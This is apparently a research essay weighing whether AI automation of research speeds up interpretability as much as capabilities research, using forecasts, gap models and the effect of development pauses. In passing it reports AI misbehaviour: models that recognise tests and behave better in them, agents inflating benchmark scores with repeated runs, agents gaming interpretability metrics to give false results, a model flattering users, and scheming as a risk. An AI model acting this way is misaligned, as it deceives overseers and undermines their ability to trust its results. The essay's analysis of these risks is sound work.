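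Interpretability scores 0.92 points below the capabilities average. Poor feedback lowers its score by 1.05 points relative to that average, but its low need for compute raises it by 1.00, so the two most heavily weighted factors almost cancel out. Most of the remaining gap comes from its greater reliance on insight (0.44 points), the risk of scheming (0.31) and weak incentives (0.31), while its shorter tasks narrow the gap by 0.24. Hard-to-check results are therefore only part of the reason interpretability trails in this model. Its one large advantage roughly offsets them but is too small to make up for the other disadvantages as well.

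### What happens when the assumptions change

Removing a factor and dividing by the remaining weights shows how much the ranking depends on it:

| Research area | All factors | Without compute | Without scheming and incentive | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 4.57 | 5.82 | 6.21 |
| Pretraining | 5.37 | 6.70 | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Post-training | 6.21 | 6.96 | 5.96 | 5.73 |
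| Data generation | 6.22 | 7.18 | 5.89 | 6.31 |
| Training efficiency | 7.09 | 7.84 | 6.86 | 6.25 |
| Agent scaffolding | 7.35 | 7.65 | 7.17 | 7.29 |

Without the compute factor, interpretability falls to last place, more than two points behind pretraining. Compute makes up 41 percent of interpretability's weighted total but only 11 percent of pretraining's. World 2 therefore depends on compute remaining a serious limit on capabilities research. If extra AI labour can easily make up for a shortage of compute, the column without the compute factor is the better guide.

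Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed. They think more research could plausibly make small experiments better predictors of large ones. Automated capabilities research might then loosen its own compute limit, and interpretability would lose part of its advantage just when it mattered. For interpretability to match the capabilities average, the compute weight would have to rise from 2.5 to about 4.8.

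Unlike the other factors, scheming and incentive don't describe how hard the research is. Scheming concerns the motives of the AI doing the work, and incentive concerns what companies choose to pay for. Without these two factors, interpretability nearly ties with data generation and post-training, so people could change much of its disadvantage against those areas. Wehner suggests, for example, that companies could commit a share of their compute to automated safety research, or use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities.

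The same change narrows the gap with training efficiency and agent scaffolding much less, and both remain more than a point ahead. Both have clear feedback and need only moderate amounts of compute. Even if interpretability were as profitable as anything else a company does, and the agents were perfectly trustworthy, these two areas would still score higher in Wehner's ratings.

Removing feedback from the comparison helps interpretability more than removing any other feature. Interpretability then overtakes post-training and comes within about 0.1 points of data generation and training efficiency. If Wehner's weights are about right, better automatic scores could therefore help interpretability more than extra money. But those scores would have to track the real goal, since an agent can make fast progress on a bad score.

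Agent scaffolding stays well ahead of interpretability in every column. Its feedback rating might be too high for future agents, because once agents can do most week-long tasks, a developer may have to wait weeks to find out whether a new version is better. But the rating would have to fall from 7.5 to about 1.25 for scaffolding's total score to match interpretability's. Training efficiency mostly avoids the problem of slow feedback, because an engineer can hold a model's abilities fixed and measure the saving.

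### How much can the ratings bear?

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. He skimmed papers from each area, read AI-written reports about its daily work, and then rated the areas himself. For data, he counted search results on Google Scholar. For engineering, he had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rate ten papers per area. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to rate every factor and averaged their ratings with his own, giving his five-eighths of the weight.

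The AI ratings are a weak check on Wehner's judgment. The three models were trained on many of the same papers and forum posts, including the common argument that safety research is hard to measure, so their agreement may only show that the argument is popular. Two decimal places also make the ratings look much more precise than they are.

Suppose each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two areas' scores then has a standard deviation of

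√2 × √(1.0² + 1.5² + 0.2² + 2.5² + 2.5² + 0.4² + 0.5²) / 8.6 ≈ 0.66

The gap between interpretability and data generation is about the same size as this error, so there would be roughly a 15 percent chance that their true order is the reverse. For interpretability and agent scaffolding, the chance would be well under 1 percent. If the errors were twice as large, these chances would rise to about 30 and 9 percent. For interpretability and pretraining, the chance would be close to 50 percent with either error size.

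Wehner's ratings may be off by more than two points. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a later and rougher exercise, gives mechanistic interpretability 5 out of 5 for feedback and 4 out of 5 for economic incentive. These would be 10 and 8 on Wehner's scale, but he gave 3.88 for both. Using the higher feedback rating alone would raise interpretability's score to 7.31, above training efficiency. Using both higher ratings would raise it to 7.55 and put interpretability first.

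That isn't a fair ranking, because the later exercise covered only safety fields, and a generous rater might also have raised the capabilities scores. But it does show how much the ranking depends on one number. The reasons for the two feedback ratings also differ less than the ratings themselves. The 5 out of 5 is based on examples such as steering a model and checking its output, or trying many settings of an existing method. According to the post, new methods should be harder and will probably need human insight.

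Interpretability projects differ in how hard they are to automate, so a single rating for the whole area can mislead. Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, separates the projects by difficulty in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, one of the sources for Wehner's factors. An agent could soon test several activation functions in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), since that is mostly execution. Devising a better way to label features and comparing it rigorously with the old one is harder. Hobbhahn expects inventing a whole new approach to be significantly harder to automate than the median capabilities project, partly because researchers have struggled for years to decide how to evaluate one. Interpretability's feedback rating of 3.88 is therefore probably too low for the SAE experiment and too high for the new approach.

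The capabilities areas are also broad, and they leave out the most ambitious work. A commenter on Wehner's post pointed out that all five belong to the current way of building language models. None covers a change like the invention of the transformer or the decision to scale it up. Wehner agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if advanced AI came from a different approach. If such a breakthrough needs rare insight, automated capabilities research may be slower than the ratings imply. But the breakthrough could also make existing interpretability tools less useful, so interpretability wouldn't necessarily catch up.

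Another problem with adding up weighted ratings is that a high rating on one factor can always make up for a low rating on another. A research team needs both the resources to run experiments and a way to tell what they show, and either is of little use without the other. A weighted geometric mean penalises uneven ratings more heavily. It gives 5.17 for interpretability, 4.63 for pretraining, 5.92 for data generation, 6.03 for post-training, 6.89 for training efficiency and 7.32 for agent scaffolding. So the choice of average matters less than the ratings themselves, although a geometric mean still allows some trade-off where a real bottleneck might allow none.

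Wehner says his model omits how easily researchers can work in parallel, where people hold up the process, the effects of partial automation, and researchers moving between areas. He also ignores the possibility that problems get harder over time. He gives data very little weight, and his measure of it covers only public material. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect AI research to be automated earlier than most work partly because AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. Giving data the same weight as feedback would widen the gap between interpretability and the capabilities average from 0.92 to 1.13, even before counting private data.

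Companies could replace some of these guesses with measurements. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues recommend comparing AI's performance on safety and capabilities tasks, and regularly asking staff how much AI speeds them up, with separate results for teams such as safety and pretraining. The surveys would be easy to run, but Wehner notes that people can badly misjudge their own speed-up. Testing AI on tasks would be more objective, but someone still has to develop more tests for interpretability.

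This comparison assumes that some fields will be automated before others. A commenter on the later exercise guesses that AI will automate all the safety fields at about the same time, because models lack a general ability to do exploratory research rather than knowledge of any one field. Wehner also allows that an advance in AI could speed up every area almost at once. The commenter's guess is more plausible for full automation than for a tenfold speed-up, which agents could reach earlier in a field with a lot of routine work.

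### Sorting tasks instead of fields

Wehner thinks that a better forecast would start from the tasks researchers do each day, since technology usually takes over particular tasks rather than whole jobs. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, does something like this for alignment research. He names five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a task:

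- whether people can check the output cheaply
- how precisely somebody has defined the task
- how soon an attempt gets useful feedback
- how many examples of similar work an AI can learn from
- how many fields of knowledge the task combines.

These properties tend to occur together, so Africa sorts tasks into four categories. Category A is specified technical work, such as training an SAE on a given layer with given settings. In March 2026, he expected most of this work to be almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months. Category B is open-ended technical work within one field, such as finding out what an SAE feature or circuit represents. Category C is turning a vague concern into a precise question, for example by defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it. Category D is strategic judgment, such as combining different kinds of evidence to decide how far to trust a model.

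Training an SAE and interpreting its features are both interpretability work, but they fall into different categories. Africa expected AI to roughly double the pace of Category C work, with no larger speedup before about September 2027. He also thinks most of the research agendas he considered are held up at this stage rather than by a lack of people to run experiments.

Africa doesn't compare alignment with capabilities research, but his categories can show how a field's mix of tasks affects its speed-up. If a field needs the different kinds of work in fixed proportions, then

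S = 1 / (sum over categories of share of time ÷ speed-up)

Suppose AI speeds up Category A work 20-fold, B 5-fold and C 2-fold, and leaves D unchanged. All the shares here are invented, as are the speed-ups apart from the doubling in C:

| | A | B | C | D | Speed-up of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 4.8 |
| Capabilities research | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 6.7 |

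If Category A work then became instant, the speed-ups would rise to 5.4 and 8.7, widening the gap. So if interpretability researchers spend more of their time on questions that agents can't yet settle, faster coding agents can speed up both fields and still leave interpretability further behind, though nobody has measured how researchers in either field actually divide their time.

Africa's list omits compute, the feature on which Wehner rates interpretability most highly. Leaving it out makes sense for sorting tasks by whether AI can do them, but it makes the list less useful for predicting progress, because an agent that can design a perfect pretraining experiment may still have to wait for the processors to run it.

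### Does Lermen's asymmetry apply to interpretability?

Lermen (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, that automated research might speed up capabilities much more than alignment, and gives two main reasons. The first is that capabilities researchers have clear metrics that a model can't easily fake. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, the best published score rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to over 85 percent by early 2026. Alignment researchers want properties such as honesty and a lack of interest in power, which are hard to define and score. The second reason is that alignment researchers face conceptual questions that capabilities researchers don't, such as what an AI should do when the people it works for give conflicting instructions.

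Lermen counts interpretability as part of alignment, but the argument fits it less well than it fits the rest of alignment. He notes that interpretability does have some benchmarks, such as SAEBench. Most interpretability researchers can also work without deciding what an aligned AI would be like. They still face conceptual problems, such as what counts as a good explanation, but an agent can ablate a circuit before anyone has solved them.

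Lermen also worries about models that recognise tests and behave better in them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This is a smaller problem for many interpretability experiments than for tests of behaviour, and interpretability can help detect it. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity detected awareness of being tested in 29 percent.

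Capabilities metrics can be gamed too. The agents in Owen and Bye's experiment inflated their scores with repeated runs. The difference from interpretability is that a fresh test can usually expose the trick. In an earlier post, *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, Lermen grants that AI could help with interpretability but warns that agents could game the current measures of explanation quality and give people false results. This problem is a better reason to expect an asymmetry between the two fields than the lack of benchmarks, because adding more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

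The post also argues that AI will probably become good at capabilities research first, because people have made rapid progress on capabilities and much less on interpretability. This is some evidence, but capabilities research has also had far more people, money and compute. If interpretability has advanced slowly because few people work on it, a large supply of AI labour might help it more than it would help a field that is already crowded.

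## If both fields speed up equally, does interpretability catch up?

If AI speeds up interpretability and capabilities research by the same factor, whichever field is behind stays behind by the same amount of work, but researchers can do that work in much less time. An equal speed-up therefore wouldn't close a gap by itself, but it would make slowing capabilities research or moving AI labour into interpretability much more effective.

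### A simple model of the gap

The numbers in this model are purely illustrative. Suppose interpretability is five years of progress behind, meaning that at its unaided pace it would need five years to become good enough to check today's best models. Each year of unaided capabilities research also creates another year of work for interpretability, so without AI the gap stays the same. AI then multiplies progress in one or both fields by ten. After t years, the gap is

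G = 5 + (S_c − S_i) · t

where S_c is the speed-up of capabilities research and S_i is the speed-up of interpretability research.

| What AI speeds up for one year | Capabilities progress | Interpretability progress | Interpretability's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither field | 1 year | 1 year | 5 years behind |
| Both fields | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years behind |
| Interpretability only | 1 year | 10 years | 4 years ahead |
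| Capabilities only | 10 years | 1 year | 14 years behind |

If both fields speed up equally, interpretability stays five years of progress behind capabilities. If capabilities research then stopped completely, interpretability would catch up in 5/S_i years, where S_i is the factor by which AI speeds up interpretability research. That is six months with a tenfold speed-up, compared with five years without AI.

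If capabilities research doesn't stop, interpretability still lags behind, but by six months instead of five years. People would use each new model for six months before they could check it properly. The shorter delay helps if a faulty model does its damage gradually, but not if the first dangerous model can do irreversible harm within weeks.

The tenfold speed-up in Wehner's forecast is well above what METR found at Anthropic, where capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company has a strong reason to give researchers more compute when they become more productive, and the extra compute also speeds up progress. If the pace exactly doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8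 times as fast on METR's estimate and less than 1.5 times as fast on Tadepalli's. If interpretability sped up by the same amount, capabilities research would have to stop for 2.8 years in the first case, and for more than 3.3 years in the second, to close a five-year gap.

Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. No one has published a comparable estimate for interpretability research.

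### No common unit

The model's main weakness is that progress in the two fields has no common unit. Capabilities researchers can use an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and which Mowshowitz cites as evidence of Anthropic's faster pace. Interpretability has no such index, and even if it did, somebody would still have to decide how much interpretability is enough for a model with a given capabilities score. "Five years behind" is therefore a judgment about how much work remains, and two well-informed people could give very different figures.

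The model also assumes that a year of capabilities progress creates exactly a year of interpretability work. If it creates k years of work instead, the gap becomes

G = 5 + (k · S_c − S_i) · t

Small departures from k = 1 matter much more when both fields move quickly. If k = 1.2, the gap grows by 0.2 years each year without AI, and by two years each year if AI speeds up both fields tenfold. If k = 0.8, a five-year gap takes 25 years to close without AI, and two and a half years with the same speed-up. So an equal speed-up mostly makes the same outcome happen sooner.

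The evidence on k is mixed. The larger Gemma models used more neurons per token, which suggests that interpretability has more to explain in each new generation. But researchers can use the same ablation software and train the same kinds of probe on each new model. A new network design could raise k suddenly by making many of these tools obsolete.

### Could AI lock in an existing gap?

Some people who work on alignment think their field, which includes interpretability, has to find ways to make models safe before capabilities research produces models that could cause a catastrophe, and then keep up as models improve further. They fear that if alignment is behind when AI takes over most research, and AI speeds up both fields equally, it will still be behind when those models are built.

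Developers could prevent this by assigning more of their AI labour to safety. A human expert in training efficiency may need a year or more to become good at interpretability, but a company could reassign ten thousand AI agents in an afternoon.

Pessimists reply that companies planning to put safety first would probably spend much more on it already. They also argue that if several companies automate research at about the same time, as they may, all the companies with most of the AI labour would have to change priorities. A company that did so alone could fall behind its rivals, because better safety methods mostly don't speed up later research as better models do. And for some years before full automation, AI may mainly multiply the output of existing researchers, far more of whom work on capabilities.

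The point about current spending is the weakest of these, since companies might change their priorities once they see that automated research is close. Competition is a more serious obstacle, but companies can share safety results. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that other companies can adopt a safety technique once its inventors publish it. One company with a large interpretability programme could therefore help the whole industry, as long as its methods worked on other companies' models and those companies acted on the results.

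Carlsmith describes the same race as two feedback loops. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built, and its safety range is the level of capability it knows how to make safe. In the capabilities loop, stronger AI systems help build even more capable ones, which pushes the frontier up. In the safety loop, stronger AI systems help with alignment research, risk assessment, coordination between companies and AI governance. The frontier has to stay inside the safety range at every stage up to superintelligence.

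Carlsmith's safety loop can succeed by outpacing the capabilities loop or by restraining it. The lock-in argument is mostly about outpacing. If AI helped people detect a dangerous model, agree on a limit and check that everyone kept to it, they could stay within the safety range even if alignment research was no faster than capabilities research. Interpretability could help by providing evidence that convinces a company or government to wait.

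### Why an equal speed-up is a natural starting point

The experimental parts of both fields will probably speed up at about the same time. Cotton-Barratt argued in November 2026 that the abilities needed to automate empirical alignment research overlap very heavily with those needed to automate capabilities research. An agent that can choose a training setup, write the code, run it and analyse the results can do the same for an experiment on a probe or an SAE.

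Cotton-Barratt concludes that speeding up the automation of empirical alignment research shouldn't be a priority, since that automation will largely arrive with automated capabilities research. He would rather people prepare complementary work, especially better definitions of what AI agents should measure. For interpretability, this would mean preparing good tests before the agents arrive, including tests of whether an explanation is faithful.

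His claim leaves out the design of metrics, so it doesn't cover all of interpretability. If AI speeds up experiments tenfold in both fields but barely speeds up the design of metrics, interpretability will gain less than capabilities research, because it depends more on new metrics. The simple model's assumption of an equal speed-up is then slightly optimistic.

Chen and colleagues describe limits that fit this division. They warn that their agents' success on measurable faults may not extend to open-ended research. They also note that people have to revise the benchmarks for each new generation of models because the tasks become too easy, so faster capabilities progress creates more of this work. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks, and somebody would have to check that again for each model too.

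### How Anthropic divides its AI labour and compute

Whether companies will reassign AI labour is partly a question about how they use it now. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026, proposes three things to track: how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, gives some of the results:

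| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Research and development led by Claude | 26%, up from almost none at the start of the year |
| Staff work in which Claude takes part | About 90% |
| Agents doing research and engineering at the same time | More than 30,000 in August |
| Compute used for safety monitoring | 6 to 12%, depending on the type of research |

The last figure is the most relevant, but it doesn't measure spending on interpretability. Monitoring agents for bad behaviour is only one kind of safety work, and a company can do a lot of it without explaining anything about a model's internal computations. The figure does suggest that most of the company's compute goes to other things, so the company could give more to safety research.

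A small transfer of resources could have a large effect on a small field. Suppose a company gives interpretability 6 percent of its AI labour and compute and capabilities research the other 94 percent, then raises interpretability's share to 12 percent. If progress is proportional to resources, interpretability now moves twice as fast, while capabilities research slows by only about 6 percent. If both fields were already sped up tenfold, the new speed-ups are 20 and 9.4, and interpretability closes a five-year gap in a little under six months.

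It matters whether the compute moves along with the labour. Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = constant × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The formula describes progress in AI software, so applying it to interpretability is a guess. If our company doubles interpretability's AI labour but doesn't change how it divides compute for experiments, the speed-up rises from 10 to 14.6 for interpretability and falls to 9.6 for capabilities research. The gap then takes a year to close. If interpretability depends less on compute than capabilities research does, the extra labour alone would speed it up by more than these figures suggest.

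The reassignment is probably easy technically, as the calculations suggest, but one company's decision slows only that company's capabilities research. If a rival that keeps its old priorities builds the most advanced models, the gap that matters is between those models and the best interpretability methods available for checking them.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic has begun a small experiment in holding back its own capabilities research. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company won't use any new model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future AI more capable until 14 days after the model is trained. He called this a first step towards a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, where AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. For future legislation, he proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency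 could lengthen.

Capabilities research doesn't stop during the wait, because researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose the previous model speeds up research eightfold and the new one tenfold, and interpretability researchers get the new one immediately. Over 14 days, interpretability gains

14 × (10 − 8) = 28 days of progress

on capabilities research. Longer waits gain more in proportion:

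| Rule for each new model | Progress gained per model | Models needed to close a five-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 28 days | 65 |
| 60-day wait | 120 days | 15 |
| 90-day wait | 180 days | 10 |
| No capabilities research at all for 14 days | 140 days | 13 |

On these assumptions, the present experiment would barely affect a five-year gap. The effect would be larger if each new model improved more on the last, because capabilities researchers would then give up more by waiting.

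This calculation leaves out how one delay can cause another. A wait that postpones the next model also postpones the research that model would have done. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the total delay if a company kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. A 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

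A delay helps interpretability more if AI has already sped the field up. With a tenfold speed-up, four weeks allow 40 weeks of progress, and five months allow 50 months, which is most of the five-year gap. With a twofold speed-up, the same delays allow only eight weeks and ten months. So even on optimistic assumptions, the 14-day wait allows less than a year of progress, whereas the proposed legal minimum could make a big difference.

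Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that Claude would take six more generations to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to the level of capability that worries him. Even if each wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, six waits would add only 84 days. He compares AI developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who propose to slow down slightly when they should stop.

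Uncertainty about when models become dangerous is also a good objection to saving a pause until AI is as helpful as possible. The simple model seems to support waiting, because a month's pause allows two months of progress with a twofold speed-up and ten with a tenfold one. But nobody can plan to stop just before a point they can't locate, and the models that give interpretability its tenfold speed-up might already be dangerous.

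The time also has to go to the right work, as the simple model assumes it does. Anthropic's promise restricts capabilities research but, unlike Wehner's proposal for a safety-only month, doesn't commit the new model to safety research during those two weeks. In September, Amodei wrote that people "must make wise use of the time we gain".

### Work that has to happen in sequence

More AI workers can't shorten every kind of work. A thousand agents can run a thousand independent experiments at once, but most of them would be idle on a task where each step depends on the result of the one before.

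Suppose that four of interpretability's five missing years consist of work that agents can divide, and the other year consists of steps that must follow one another. AI speeds up the divisible work tenfold and the sequence only twofold. With capabilities research stopped, catching up would take

4/10 + 1/2 = 0.9 years

or almost 11 months instead of six. An unlimited number of agents would still need six months for the sequence. If three of the five years were sequential, the total would be 1.7 years.

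AI systems can think faster than people, so they can speed up a chain of reasoning even when they can't split it into parts to work on at the same time. They have more trouble speeding up steps that have to wait for something else, such as a long training run, a human decision or a new model to study.

The field's move from neurons to SAEs, and partly back again, is a good example of sequential work. A thousand agents could have trained the SAEs and run the practical tests much sooner, but they would have had less reason to go back to neurons before seeing the disappointing results.

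Capabilities research also includes long stretches of work that must be done in sequence. DeepSeek-V3 took almost two months to pretrain, and more researchers wouldn't have shortened that run. If every generation of models needs a new run of that length, capabilities research may fall short of a tenfold speed-up even with unlimited labour. So sequential work makes interpretability less likely to catch up only if it makes up a larger share of interpretability research than of capabilities research. Surveying what existing models do is easy to divide among researchers, but working out what a good explanation would be probably isn't, since each attempt draws on the failures of earlier ones.

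### Is intelligence what holds the research back?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes the idea that smarter AI will automatically make alignment research more productive. Some researchers and forecasters have used this idea to argue that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

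In the simple model, a critical period of 6 to 12 months at ten times the normal pace would give interpretability five to ten years of progress. That would close the gap if capabilities research stood still. If institutions limited the speed-up to a factor of two, the same period would give only one to two years of progress.

Some barriers in interpretability are structural. Few organisations have enough qualified people to review everything that thousands of agents could produce. Outside researchers may not have access to the internals of an unreleased model. If a detector gives a warning shortly before a release, somebody needs the authority to delay the release. A better research agent could strengthen the evidence for the warning, but it couldn't give anyone that authority.

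AI may reduce some of these barriers. Automated reviewers already catch many faults, and a good AI assistant could help an organisation hire people or write procedures. I think the paper's main claim still holds up well for interpretability, because the field's results are useful only if people trust and act on them. Capabilities research also needs institutions, but companies have already built them and profit when they work. An interpretability team that finds a serious fault may cost its employer money. Companies would therefore do well to settle, before the critical period begins, who reviews the results and who can stop a release, since making these arrangements probably won't get ten times faster.

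### Do interpretability findings also speed up capabilities research?

Some interpretability findings help people build better models. Potts (2025) gives several examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what a network responded to in an image, and used it to find a network that set a record on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Later, researchers discovered induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. This discovery led to better state-space models, an alternative to the transformer. Other researchers found that image models needed spare slots for storing information, and improved the models by adding them.

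Potts also credits careful study of transformers with better ways of representing a word's position in a text, which helped make today's very long prompts possible. He defines interpretability broadly, to include informal analysis that many people would regard as ordinary machine learning. A narrower definition would shorten his list. He is also defending the field against the complaint that it hasn't improved models, so he has reason to choose the most favourable cases.

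The simple model can include this spillover. Let β be the share of interpretability progress that also counts as capabilities progress. If AI speeds up interpretability alone for a year, capabilities research advances by

1 + 10β years

Interpretability finishes three years ahead instead of four if β is 0.1, and at the same time as capabilities if β is 0.4. Nobody has measured β, and it is hard to define precisely without a common unit. The examples suggest that it is above zero, but if it were as high as 0.4, accounts of how AI has advanced would probably feature interpretability much more prominently.

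A finding can also do harm while narrowing the gap. Suppose dangerous models are three years away, and interpretability research requires a series of sequential steps that will take two and a half years. A new finding completes two years' worth of divisible interpretability work but also brings dangerous models a year closer. The gap shrinks by a year, but the sequential steps still take two and a half years and only two remain, so interpretability now arrives too late.

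Researchers don't need to avoid every finding that might improve a model. A method that explains how a network learns may be essential for safety, and a company could often find the same improvement by trial and error. But the field's choice of projects matters. A better deception detector would probably do little to help a team lower test loss, while a fast way to find the most useful training data would help a lot.

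In August 2025, Potts didn't yet see a success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users extremely, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes by ordinary analysis and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. Anthropic's later experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested better illustrate what looking inside a model can add. Potts advises the field to win over sceptics by producing more concrete improvements to models and relying less on AI safety as its purpose. That might bring interpretability more researchers and money, but more of its progress would then also speed up capabilities research.
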